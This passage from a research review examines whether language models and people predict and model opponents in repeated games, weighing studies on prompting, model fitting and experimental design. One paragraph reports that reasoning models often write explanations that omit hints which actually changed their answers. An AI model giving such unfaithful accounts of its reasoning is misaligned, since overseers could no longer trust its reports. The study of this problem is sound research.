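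Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling, but the wording of a prompt could explain part of it. Their step-by-step version of the prediction prompt includes a question about which option the other player chose, followed by an instruction to "choose the best action". A model might take this as a request for its own best move. In rock-paper-scissors, that answer would always be wrong as a prediction, because no move is the best reply to itself. The best reply in the Battle of the Sexes is to match the other player, so the same answer would be correct, and the DeepSeek model predicted 97.2% of moves in that game. If the DeepSeek model received this wording, some of its apparent mistakes may have been good choices for its own move. However, guessing among three moves is also harder than guessing between two, which could explain some of the difference between the games.

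Even without this problem, good play wouldn't require good predictions. A payoff-only learner beats a constant opponent by learning which of its own moves wins. The table-based learner, the score-keeping program described earlier, both predicts and plays well, but its predictions come from a separate count of the opponent's past moves and have no influence on its play. So even when a model does both well, we can't infer that its predictions guide its play.

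Prediction and play were both poor when the opponent reacted to the model's moves. Against a script that always beat the model's last move, the DeepSeek model correctly predicted 38.6% of moves and had a regret of 0.91, close to random play. Three other models, each prompted in nine ways, had regrets between 0.90 and 1.54. The table-based learner's regret was about 0.2.

These scores are now out of date. The DeepSeek model of early 2025 already did not fail against constant opponents, and the models that failed most clearly are much older. But the experiments still show that a model can predict its opponent well and play badly, or play well despite predicting badly, so a researcher can't use one measure as a substitute for the other in a newer model without checking.

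### Asking for the prediction first

A model that doesn't use its predictions may need to state them before it moves. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested this idea with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. People often take turns in this game, so one of the scripted partners alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, which earns 50 points over ten rounds, compared with 85 for taking turns.

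GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the pattern. When the experimenters asked it for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. They then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method it began to alternate in round 5, the same round in which its predictions had become reliable in the earlier test of its own game. This is a good sign that the stated prediction was guiding its choice.

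In an experiment with 195 participants, those who played the Battle of the Sexes with the predict-first version of GPT-4 coordinated more often and scored higher than those who played with ordinary GPT-4. They were also more likely to think that their partner was human. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two groups' scores didn't differ detectably.

However, the new prompt also gave GPT-4 room to reason, while ordinary GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, a word or piece of a word. Any reasoning might have helped, whether or not it included a prediction. When Riemer and colleagues gave Mixtral its own predictions, which were 92% correct, its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.643, compared with 0.648 when they gave it no prediction and told it to reason step by step. The predictions had no detectable benefit over general reasoning.

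Even when Llama 3 70B was told what the opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising points. The table-based learner had lower regret than the model in both cases, though it had to discover everything for itself. The moves in this test were named with neutral letters, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock. Removing the payoff table from the prompt lowered the model's regret to 0.103. Removing the history of the game instead raised it to 1.275, which is worse than random play.

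Even with the opponent's next move and the payoffs available, Llama 3 couldn't reliably work out the best reply. It did well when it could see what its own moves had earned, which is the information a payoff-only learner uses. This suggests that when a correct prediction doesn't guide a model's play, the model may simply be failing to work out the best reply from it.

### Hypotheses in words

A prediction of one move is a thin description of an opponent. Cross and colleagues built their model of human play around fuller ones. Their agent, Hypothetical Minds, uses GPT-4o to write a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as that it counters the agent's last move. It tests its best five hypotheses by having each predict the next move. A hypothesis with value $V$ is then updated by

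$$V_{\text{new}}=V+0.3\,(r-V)$$

where $r$ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a value exceeds 0.7, which in the long run corresponds to being right 85% of the time, the agent relies on that hypothesis until its value drops again. Otherwise it uses its latest guess.

Cross and colleagues compared these hypotheses with what people wrote about their opponents after 300 rounds. Both groups recognised some of the simple patterns but sometimes described a patterned opponent as random or as favouring one move. One person noticed that the opponent was copying their last move and so cycled through the three moves in order. Another wrote that playing rock, paper and scissors in order always led to a win or a tie. Cross and colleagues count this as recognising that the opponent's moves followed from its own previous move, but the person described only the results of their own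 sequence. A payoff-only learner that kept scores for sequences could have learned the same thing.

The prompt asked for the opponent's strategy, so the agent's hypotheses had to be about the opponent. It also said that the opponent was an algorithm that might not adapt. Cross and colleagues call the part of the agent that produces these hypotheses its theory-of-mind module, but the hypotheses they print are policy models. These hypotheses describe which move follows which and don't mention what the opponent believes or wants.

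One of the agent's failures is good evidence that its hypotheses affected its moves. Against the bot that copied the agent's last move, the agent often concluded that the bot was playing whatever beat that move. If the agent has just played rock, it expects paper and plays scissors, but the bot copies rock and wins. The agent then expects rock and plays paper, and loses to the copied scissors. A player who consistently acts on this mistake loses nearly every round, and the agent scored below chance. It would have done better by ignoring its hypothesis and guessing at random. GPT-4o with no instruction to reason was the only version that beat this bot more often than chance.

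When Cross and colleagues replaced the agent's hypothesis with a correct description of the bot, the agent won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots, including the one that copies. It still struggled against the seventh, whose rule took 352 words to describe. A hint about what to watch for, without the rule itself, raised the agent's win rates to 67% and 72% against two bots whose moves depended on the last result. People had won about 40% of rounds against those two bots.

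These results show that written hypotheses can guide this agent's play, but not that GPT-4o forms and uses such hypotheses by itself. The surrounding program inserts the chosen hypothesis into the prompt and instructs the model to use it. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without this program, it won between 14% and 50% of rounds against the four simplest bots.

### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

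Many current models write out their reasoning before they move, and it often includes sentences like "they have played rock five times, so I expect rock again". This text may not show how the model chose its move. Riemer and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, which found that language models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers.

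Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to have helped produce it than reasoning written afterward, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a reasoning model's answer, the model usually didn't mention the hint. A model playing rock-paper-scissors could likewise choose paper because paper has been winning, but write a plausible paragraph about its opponent instead.

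In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of 14 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a one-round game. Two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. Suppose they are a baker and a gardener, and the words are *oven*, *spade*, *apron* and *money*. If each knows the other's profession, *apron* is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, and both know this, they should pick *spade*. If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick *money*, the common word unrelated to either profession.

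Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the second condition, most of the other models made it in only about 20–30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about who its partner was and what that partner knew. So, at least in this task, prompting a model to think about the other player can still make a difference in 2026.

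Prompts of this kind also made weaker models write about their partner's knowledge, but what they wrote often contradicted the facts in the prompt. A researcher who only counted references to beliefs would have overrated these models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently wrote coherent reasoning that led to the right choice. This fits the idea that sound reasoning about the partner produces good choices, but more capable models might simply be better at both. There is also some doubt about the grading, because Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, to judge the reasoning of all the models.

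### Changing the prediction

Experimenters can test directly whether a stated prediction guides a model's play by changing the prediction and seeing whether the move changes too. Suppose a model has been playing an opponent that always chooses rock, and writes that it expects rock. The experimenter changes "rock" to "scissors" in the prediction, changes nothing else, and lets the model choose its move. If the prediction guides its play, the model should switch from paper to rock. If it still plays paper, the prediction did not affect its choice.

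The inserted predictions need counterbalancing, just as scripted opponents do. Suppose the experimenter picks 30 points in the match and inserts rock, paper and scissors as the prediction ten times each. A model that follows the predictions makes the best reply to all 30, while a model that ignores them and always plays paper does so only for the ten predictions of rock. Ignoring the predictions therefore gives a score of one third. Each trial should start from a saved copy of the original match, because a model could reasonably stop following the inserted predictions after several have failed.

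Riemer and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave models their own predictions. Some of these were often wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, only 58.7% of the predictions Mixtral made in answer to a question were correct. But the experimenters didn't choose which predictions would be false, and they reported regret averaged over true and false ones. Against a constant opponent, a true prediction favours the same reply as the history of the game, so a good move could come from either source. A false prediction can favour a different reply from the history, but not in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a constant partner, defecting is the best reply to both possible predictions, so a model that used them perfectly would never change its move.

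A model might also follow the inserted text out of obedience. If the prompt says that the other player will choose scissors, playing rock shows that the model can use information from a trusted source. Editing a sentence in the model's own reasoning comes closer to testing how it normally plays. The experimenter should also edit a sentence that ought not to affect the model's move, such as a remark about the number of rounds left against a constant opponent, to check that its play doesn't change after just any edit.

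If the move changes to match the edited prediction but doesn't change after the irrelevant edit, the written prediction helps produce the move. The prediction could still come from counting past moves, so this is evidence of a working policy model at most. To test for an agent model, the experimenter would have to edit a statement about what the opponent believes or wants, let the language model predict the opponent's move, and check that both the prediction and the reply change to match. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the language model may form predictions that it never writes down, which editing its text can't change.

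## Can a model fitted to choices show which learner produced them?

Experimenters can edit a player's written predictions only if the player writes them down. Apes don't, people rarely do, and many language models return only a move. The experimenter must then work out from the moves alone which learning rule would most probably have produced them. Much of the evidence for mentalizing in games, including the hide-and-seek results, comes from comparing learning rules in this way.

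### How the comparison works

Researchers have to express each candidate learner as a formula that gives every possible move a probability. Pure win-stay lose-shift never breaks its rule, so one exception would exclude it. They therefore add some noise.

Suppose the opponent that has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once played the scissors last, beating the player's paper. Hedge, with a rate of 0.3, now gives paper a probability of 82% and rock 10%. A win-stay lose-shift player who follows the rule 90% of the time gives paper 10% and the other two moves 45% each. Choosing paper again is therefore about eight times as probable under Hedge as under win-stay lose-shift, while choosing rock is about four and a half times as probable under win-stay lose-shift as under Hedge. Multiplying the probabilities of the player's choices over all rounds gives the likelihood of the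 whole record, and fitting a rule means finding the parameter values that maximize this likelihood.

A rule with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any record better, so the comparison needs a penalty. One common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of choices and $L$ the likelihood. The rule with the lowest value wins. With 120 choices, an extra parameter has to make the record about 11 times as probable to pay for itself. Another option is cross-validation, which fits the rule to some of the data and scores its predictions of the rest.

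Some candidate always ranks first, even if all of them are wrong, so a careful study adds two checks. In a model recovery test, the researcher simulates players who use each candidate rule, runs the comparison on their choices and counts how often it selects the right rule. If half of the simulated fictitious players are classified as reinforcement learners, the same classification of a real player is weak evidence. Parameter recovery is a weaker test because it only checks whether fitting the right rule returns the right parameter values. A method can pass it and still select the wrong rule.

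The other check is to let the fitted rule play whole matches by itself and see whether it behaves like the real player. A rule can fail this check even when it predicts single moves well, because each of those predictions is based on what the real player did up to that point.

No test could distinguish Hedge from its smoothed fictitious-play counterpart, so finding that fictitious play fits a player's choices best is no evidence that the player holds beliefs about the opponent.

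### A warning from economics

Rules with different formulas can also be hard to separate. Suppose a player faces an opponent that always plays rock for 100 rounds. If the player starts with paper, both win-stay lose-shift and fictitious play keep choosing paper, so the record can't show which rule it uses. If it starts with rock, fictitious play switches to paper, while win-stay lose-shift switches to paper or scissors with equal probability. If the player then chooses paper, the odds become two to one in favour of fictitious play, and the remaining 98 rounds don't change them.

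Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four methods that economists used to identify people's learning rules. He simulated players with known rules and checked whether each method could identify the rule that produced the choices. All four had difficulty, and he concluded that typical tests have little power to reject incorrect models. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, he reported a new experiment that collected other kinds of data to get around this problem. Its results suggested that people change their decision rule as they play. If so, fitting one rule to a whole session describes an average of several rules, and perhaps none that the person used.

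Rock-paper-scissors may be an especially bad game for telling learning rules apart. When both players are close to equilibrium, every move earns about the same, so a rule that tracks payoffs and a rule that tracks the opponent's moves both predict nearly even choices. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, used simulations to study how well statistical estimators perform in a game of this type. James and Reagle, in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, used simulated bidders to study why a model's parameters are hard to recover. The bidders learned by experience-weighted attraction, the formula that combines reinforcement and belief learning. James and Reagle first measured how much each parameter affects a bidder's attraction to its options. A parameter with little effect on attraction will also have little effect on the choices.

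The answer also depends on which models the researcher compares. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, compared two models that attribute a level of reasoning to the opponent with a version of fictitious play that gives recent moves more weight. For people facing the most sophisticated opponents, the squared errors in predicting their scores were 0.0009 and 0.0008 for the reasoning models and 0.0082 for fictitious play. For people facing the simplest opponents, fictitious play did worse than a model that chose at random. But payoffs varied between games, and in some games one move was rational for the opponent whatever its level. Counting past moves ignores payoffs, so fictitious play was a weak alternative, and the reasoning models' better fit doesn't show that people were reasoning about a mind.

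### Programs evolved to predict choices

Wang and colleagues tried to look beyond the rules that researchers had already thought of. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and keeps the ones that score well. Here a program scored well if it was simple and predicted a player's next move in games it hadn't been fitted to. They then analysed the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

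The human data came from Brockbank and Vul's 2024 experiments, in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, each against one of 15 bots. Seven of the bots are the ones Cross and colleagues used, which follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. The other eight learn by counting some pattern in the player's moves, such as what the player tends to choose after each move. They use the counts to predict the next move and always play whatever beats it. Wang and colleagues had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the smaller open model GPT OSS 120B) play 20 games against every bot.

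The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. They did no better than chance against the most complicated of the seven fixed-rule bots, where people also fail, but they did well against the next two most complicated, where people won at close to the chance rate. The two hardest learning bots exploited people and GPT OSS 120B, while the three stronger models scored slightly above chance against them. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on.

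The programs that AlphaEvolve produced for these players all keep scores for the player's own moves and some record of how often the opponent makes each move. Wang and colleagues call this record an opponent model.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for own moves | 27, by both players' last moves | 27, by both players' last moves | 27, by both players' last moves | 3 |
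| Frequencies of the opponent's moves | 3 | 9, by its last move | 27, by its last two moves | 3 |
| Credit for moves not played | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models win more because they maintain more complex opponent models than people do. Another possible reason, shown in the table, is that the programs for the stronger models also learn from what the other moves would have earned, while the program for people doesn't. Late in the games against the fixed-rule bots, people won about as often as the stronger models, so much of the difference was in how fast they learned. In Hoehn's poker experiment, giving credit to strategies that the learner wasn't using removed much of a similar gap.

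Memory could also matter. The language models received the full history of the game before every move, while people saw each round's result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. A person who couldn't recall what the bot had played after each of its earlier moves would look like a player with a three-entry table, no matter how they reasoned. Wang and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to everybody, so their program describes an average person.

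The exact size of the tables is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues scored each program by the typical probability it gave to the player's actual move. Random guessing would score 0.333, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. When they refitted the programs for the three stronger models to one another's games, every score was within 0.017 of the best, although one program has a table three times as large as the others.

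The printed code for people uses the three frequencies as weights when it updates its scores for the person's own moves. A payoff-only learner could do the same by treating the opponent's recent mix of moves as a description of its situation, so even the claim that people had a policy model depends on how one reads the program. The programs may also reflect the system that wrote them. AlphaEvolve's language model was prompted to act as an expert in behavioural game theory, a field whose learning rules often contain a forecast of the opponent. Wang and colleagues found some kind of opponent model in most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the same language model wrote all of these programs. A recovery test could help by simulating players that only keep scores for their own moves and checking whether AlphaEvolve gives them an opponent model anyway.

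Wang and colleagues checked that the programs reproduce the real win rates by replaying recorded games one round at a time. After the program chose a move, the next round continued from the real player's move instead. The program's mistakes therefore never accumulated, which made this check easier to pass than one where the program plays a whole game.

They describe the programs as "mechanistic hypotheses", not as the way people or language models actually decide. They make a stronger claim when they hypothesise that the improvement in rock-paper-scissors reflects a general improvement in theory of mind. None of the programs attributes a belief or a goal to the opponent, and at most the programs are policy models with tables of different sizes.

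### Fitting rules that attribute reasoning

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, started from candidates that do attribute reasoning to the opponent. They tested 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models in two games. The models were versions of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all from 2025 or earlier. All except GPT-5 also played with the prompt that Akata and colleagues introduced, which asks the model to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

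In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The people and language models always played the employee, for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that used the influence rule, which takes into account how the program's own moves affect the other player. Judging by the formulas and scores that Sohail and colleagues report, the employee earned 50 points for working when the employer inspected or shirking when it didn't, and nothing otherwise. Flipping a coin would therefore average 25 points per round against any employer.

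Sohail and colleagues compared four possible explanations for the employee's choices: reinforcement learning, fictitious play, the influence rule, and working at a fixed rate without learning. They treat fictitious play as first-order mentalizing and the influence rule as second-order.

| Player | Points per round | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Influence rule |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence rule |
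| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | Influence rule |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | No learning rule beat the fixed rate |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | Influence rule |

Sohail and colleagues conclude that asking the models for a prediction moved them towards strategic mentalizing and improved their play by improving their predictive reasoning. The models' predictions don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice more accurately than chance, DeepSeek was no better than chance, and Gemini was significantly worse than chance, yet all three earned far more than they had without being asked for a prediction.

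Comparing the models with a coin-flipper helps explain this. Without the prompt, all three models earned much less than 25 points. DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could learn to inspect them nearly every time. Any change that made them less rigid, even choosing at random, would have raised their scores. With the prompt, DeepSeek did about as well as a coin-flipper and Gemini still did worse. Yet the influence rule clearly fitted Gemini's choices best, so Gemini counts as a second-order mentalizer even though it predicted its opponent less accurately than a coin would. The rule describes how Gemini's choices depended on earlier moves, and a player can show that pattern without understanding the employer.

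### When the winning rule fails to play like the player

Sohail and colleagues also simulated whole matches with the winning rules. The simulated reinforcement learners played very differently from the models they were supposed to describe. The real models almost always shirked, but DeepSeek's simulated counterpart worked in 66% of rounds and GPT-4.1's in 59%. The simulated learners also earned about 27 and 26 points per round, respectively, far more than the real models.

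Reinforcement learning could win the comparison because it predicted one move at a time. After 50 rounds of shirking, a rule that has built up a high score for shirking will correctly predict more of it. A reinforcement learner that plays the match itself from the beginning will presumably discover that working earns more once the employer inspects often, and DeepSeek never did. On average, DeepSeek worked in about two of the 150 rounds and switched less than once. A player who worked at random that often would switch about four times, which may be why the fixed-rate rule fitted worse. But DeepSeek was hardly learning from reward, since it repeated the same choice for almost the entire match.

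The influence rule did better. Its simulations matched people's rate of working, rate of switching and earnings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to within the 0.05 margin that Sohail and colleagues allowed. However, it beat the fixed-rate rule only narrowly. Across about 10,000 human choices, it gave the typical choice a probability about 0.3 percentage points higher than the fixed-rate rule did, with both at about 54%. People switched between working and shirking in 45.5% of rounds, compared with about 44.6% for someone who worked just as often but at random.

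As further support for their reading, Sohail and colleagues report that people with a higher estimated influence weight switched more and earned more. They estimated the weight from the same choices, so its relation to switching comes partly from the estimation method.

Players simulated with the influence rule fitted to GPT-5 switched in 42.6% of rounds, while the real ones switched in 53.1%, so the rule missed something about GPT-5's play. It may be a plain tendency to alternate, which none of the four candidate rules includes. GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt switched in 69.6% of rounds and earned the most of any group. Against an opponent that tracks the player's past moves, alternating can earn a lot without any model of the opponent, as it did in hide-and-seek.

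### CHASE and opponents of different depth

Sohail and colleagues used, for rock-paper-scissors, a richer model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), which comes from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. Like 2-ToM, it describes a player who works out how deeply the opponent is reasoning. Suppose Anne is playing Sally, and both have mostly chosen paper lately. Using level-k reasoning, Anne expects Sally to choose paper if Sally is at level 0, scissors at level 1 and rock at level 2.

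Anne starts by treating the three levels as equally likely. Suppose a player at any level makes the move expected at that level 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time. If Sally plays rock, the probability that she is at level 2 rises from one third to 80%. Anne then averages the three levels' predictions, weighted by these probabilities, and plays a noisy best reply. If both players' habits stay the same, she gives rock a probability of 66% on the next round and plays paper. CHASE has five adjustable parameters, including the greatest depth at which the player can reason.

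The checks on CHASE are better than most. CHASE gave the best account of the choices of 553 people in nine variants of the game. The model recovery test did not cleanly separate reinforcement learning from versions of experience-weighted attraction, but it separated both from CHASE. Simulated CHASE players adapted to different opponents much as people did, while simulated players from the other models did not.

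But a recovery test can only distinguish between the models it includes. The main competing models here didn't base their predictions on the last few moves, so we don't know whether a transition-table learner would be misidentified as CHASE. The artificial opponents add to this concern because they used a simplified version of CHASE. The best reply to a level-2 opponent is by definition a level-3 move, so any player that learns to beat this opponent will make the moves CHASE predicts, however it learned them. This objection doesn't apply to the games between two people, where CHASE also did best.

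Sohail and colleagues reused this game, with opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2. CHASE fitted people and DeepSeek best, but when DeepSeek predicted first, fictitious play fitted it best. GPT-5 was best fitted by ToMk, another model of recursive reasoning, which has three parameters and a simpler method of updating confidence in each level.

The penalty for complexity strongly affected these results. Before the penalty, CHASE had the best fit in every group. CHASE has two more parameters than ToMk, so to match ToMk's score under the Bayesian information criterion, it must make a record of 120 choices 120 times as probable as ToMk does, or about 4% more probable per choice. For GPT-5, the two models fitted equally well before the penalty, so the result gives little evidence about which kind of recursive reasoning GPT-5 used, if it used any.

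The rule that best fit DeepSeek's choices was reinforcement learning in the inspection game and adaptive mentalizing in rock-paper-scissors. When DeepSeek was asked to predict its opponent's move before choosing, fictitious play fit best in both games. Predicting first therefore appeared to make it more sophisticated in the inspection game and less sophisticated in rock-paper-scissors, although its average score in rock-paper-scissors didn't change detectably. These labels seem more likely to describe how DeepSeek's moves looked in a particular game than to identify a way of thinking it brings to games in general.

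### Why did GPT-5 do better against deeper opponents?

GPT-5 won more than people and DeepSeek against all three opponents. Its average score per round also rose by about 0.06 with each increase in the opponent's level, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23, or by 0.12 when it predicted first. Sohail and colleagues interpret this as flexible adaptation to increasingly sophisticated opponents. A learner that only counts the opponent's moves is unlikely to explain the result. But more steps of reasoning don't necessarily make a scripted opponent harder to beat. Interpreting the rise would require knowing how much the best possible player could win against each opponent and how well a transition-table learner would do.

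The comparison with people is also uneven. Each person played all three opponents, in an order that Sohail and colleagues balanced across people, but each run of a language model such as GPT-5 played only one. For the model fitting, the researchers joined three runs, one against each opponent, into one artificial player, and they found that the choice of runs made no significant difference to the parameter estimates. The language models therefore carried nothing over from an earlier opponent, and the balanced order controlled for something that only affected people. The language models were also given the last ten rounds before every move, whereas people had to remember them and had only three seconds to choose.

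CHASE can estimate which level a player attributes to the opponent in each round. By this measure, GPT-5 responded at the right level to all three opponents, but for people this was clear only against level 0. Sohail and colleagues left out the 45% of rounds in which no level had a probability above one half. Among the players that CHASE classed as able to adapt, those who responded at the right level more often did not score significantly higher in any group, which is odd if the measure captures the skill that wins the game.

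The estimates for people also vary a lot between samples. CHASE put 79% of participants in the original study at the greatest depth it allows, but only 43% (80 of 184) when Sohail and colleagues fitted it to their own sample.

### Reading an opponent model from a low win-stay rate

Some studies look for a telltale pattern in the moves instead of fitting a model. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 46 adults playing rock-paper-scissors. The participants believed they were playing one of the experimenters, but a program had set the results in advance so that everyone would win, lose and tie a third of the time, however they played. The participants chose their moves freely, so the program must have picked the opponent's move to produce the planned result.

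After a win, people repeated their move 25.8% of the time, less than the one third expected from random play. Zheltyakova and colleagues see this as a sign of opponent modelling, because a player might expect the opponent to notice a winning move and counter it. The low rate is good evidence against win-stay lose-shift and simple reinforcement learning, which both predict more repetition after a win. But people also repeated their move only 29.3% of the time after a loss and 26.4% after a tie. Worry that the opponent will counter a winning move does not obviously explain why people avoided repetition almost as much after a tie as after a win.

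Zheltyakova and colleagues add that when people changed their move twice in a row, they tended to switch to the move they hadn't used in the previous two rounds. They did this 55.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. The paper argues that this requires modelling how one's own actions shape the opponent's expectations. But a player could produce the same pattern by remembering their own last two moves and slightly avoiding both. People who try to make a random sequence often switch too much, so wanting to look random would be enough to produce the pattern.

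The brain scans don't settle whether participants were modelling their opponent. During the game, activity increased in several regions that researchers associate with theory of mind. In the comparison task, participants pressed the button for a shape they already knew to be correct, and they got it right almost every time. The game added an opponent, but also uncertainty, a free choice and the prospect of losing. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* similarly points out that activity in one of these regions, the temporoparietal junction, isn't specific to mentalizing, so it can't show by itself that a person is doing it.

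## Which changes to the game would separate the learners?

Against a steady opponent, most successful learners end up making the same moves, so fitting models to more of those moves won't do much to tell the learners apart. Partway through the match, an experimenter can instead change something that only some learners take into account. Psychologists have long done this with animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill. When these rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered pellets, but they still pressed it less than rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets. A rat that stored only a score for how well pressing had worked would have gone on pressing, because pressing had always been rewarded.

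### Six changes and five players

In an example game, the player and the opponent each choose A or B. The player earns +1 for matching the opponent's move and −1 otherwise. The opponent earns 2 points for A and 1 for B, whatever the player does, and the player knows this. The opponent has chosen A for 20 rounds, and the player has settled on A as well. The experimenter makes one change before round 21. The table gives the first move each kind of player should make after the change.

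| Change before round 21 | Win-stay lose-shift | Hedge | Fictitious play | Transition table | Agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the opponent's moves and the results | A | A | A | A | A |
| Pay the player for differing instead of matching | A | A | B | B | B |
| Announce that B now pays the opponent 3 | A | A | A | A | B |
| Show the opponent a false notice that B pays it 3 | A | A | A | A | B |
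| Give both moves new names | Guess | Guess | Guess | Guess | New name for A |
| Bring back an opponent who preferred B | A | A | A | A | B |

For Hedge with a learning rate of 0.15, "A" means that the probability of choosing A is at least 95%. The player knows that the notice in the fourth row is false. The returning opponent in the last row chose B for ten rounds before the current opponent arrived.

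Hiding information doesn't separate the learners by itself. If only the opponent's moves are hidden, a player can work them out from its own move and the result. For example, a player who chooses A and loses a point knows that the opponent chose B, and the same kind of inference works in rock-paper-scissors. Hiding the results as well is useful in combination with another change, because the player then can't learn from what happens next. Adams and Dickinson did much the same by withholding the pellets.

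The results in the last two rows depend on how a learner stores its experience. A fictitious player that kept separate counts for each opponent would also choose B when the earlier opponent returned, and one that knew which new name had replaced which old one could transfer its counts to the new names. A correct first move in these rows therefore shows that the player organised its memory usefully, which it can do without attributing a goal to anyone.

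### The announced payoff change

Suppose the experimenter announces that B now earns the opponent 3 points, and the opponent switches to B permanently. A player with an agent model immediately expects B. The other four players are uncoupled, meaning they take no account of the opponent's payoffs, so they stay on A in round 21 and lose. Here are the results for the next 40 rounds, with guesses averaged out.

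| Player | Move in round 21 | When it favours B | Points, rounds 21–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent model | B | Round 21 | +40 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | A | Round 22 | +38 |
| Transition table | A | Round 23 | +37 |
| Fictitious play | A | Round 42 | −1 |
| Hedge | A | Round 42 | −1 |

Old counts slow fictitious play, as they did when the opponent switched from rock to paper, and it finishes 41 points behind the agent model. Win-stay lose-shift loses once, switches, and finishes only two points behind. The first move separates the agent model from the other learners, while the speed of recovery mostly reflects how quickly a learner discards old evidence.

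Some tests of language models measure only how they recover after an opponent changes strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced one scripted strategy with another in the middle of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models detected the change within a few rounds but adapted more slowly than people did. Because the switch was unannounced, even a perfect agent model would have needed evidence of it before adapting, so the result doesn't show whether either group was thinking about the opponent's goals.

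One correct first move is weak evidence too, because a player who guesses gets it right half the time. A player might also switch after any announcement, or choose whichever move the announcement mentions. Four different announcements can control for this:

- B rises from 1 to 3, so the opponent should switch to B.
- B rises from 1 to 1.5, so it should stay on A.
- A falls from 2 to 0, so it should switch to B.
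- A falls from 2 to 1.5, so it should stay on A.

A player who always switches, never switches, or always picks the move mentioned is right in two of the four cases. Only a player who compares the opponent's two payoffs gets all four right. With three matches for each announcement, a player who guesses gets at least ten of the twelve right less than 2% of the time. The experimenter should hide the results after each announcement, or a generic learner could gradually work out which announcements come before a switch.

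A wrong first move is harder to interpret, because a player with a good agent model might still stay on A if it thinks the opponent acts out of habit or hasn't read the announcement. The false notice helps because it changes what the opponent believes without changing its real payoffs. A player who considers that belief expects B, while one who looks only at the real payoffs expects A.

### The player's own payoffs

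Of the changes in the table, only rewarding the player for differing instead of matching separates Hedge from smoothed fictitious play. It does so because Hedge's totals still contain the old payoffs, and it would take 20 rounds of losses to make the two totals equal. This change doesn't separate a policy model from an agent model, since both predict A and reply with B.

Payoffs can also separate learners without changing during the match. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, designed a game in which both roles earn the same at equilibrium. The move with the largest possible payoff is the one to play most often in the first role and least often in the second, so a learner that chases large rewards plays badly in the second, unfavourable role. When equally sophisticated programs played each other, the one in the favourable role earned more.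 When people played each other, only 15% of those in the unfavourable role finished ahead.

Reinforcement learning best described fewer than 10% of these people, and the influence rule fitted most of them. Griessinger and colleagues look for a shift from reward-based to belief-based learning, but they count fictitious play as belief-based, so a player can make that shift by counting the opponent's moves. They also report that people in the unfavourable role who scored higher on strategic learning played closer to equilibrium, with a correlation of −0.65 between the learning score and the distance from equilibrium. Both measures come from the same choices, which could account for some of the correlation.

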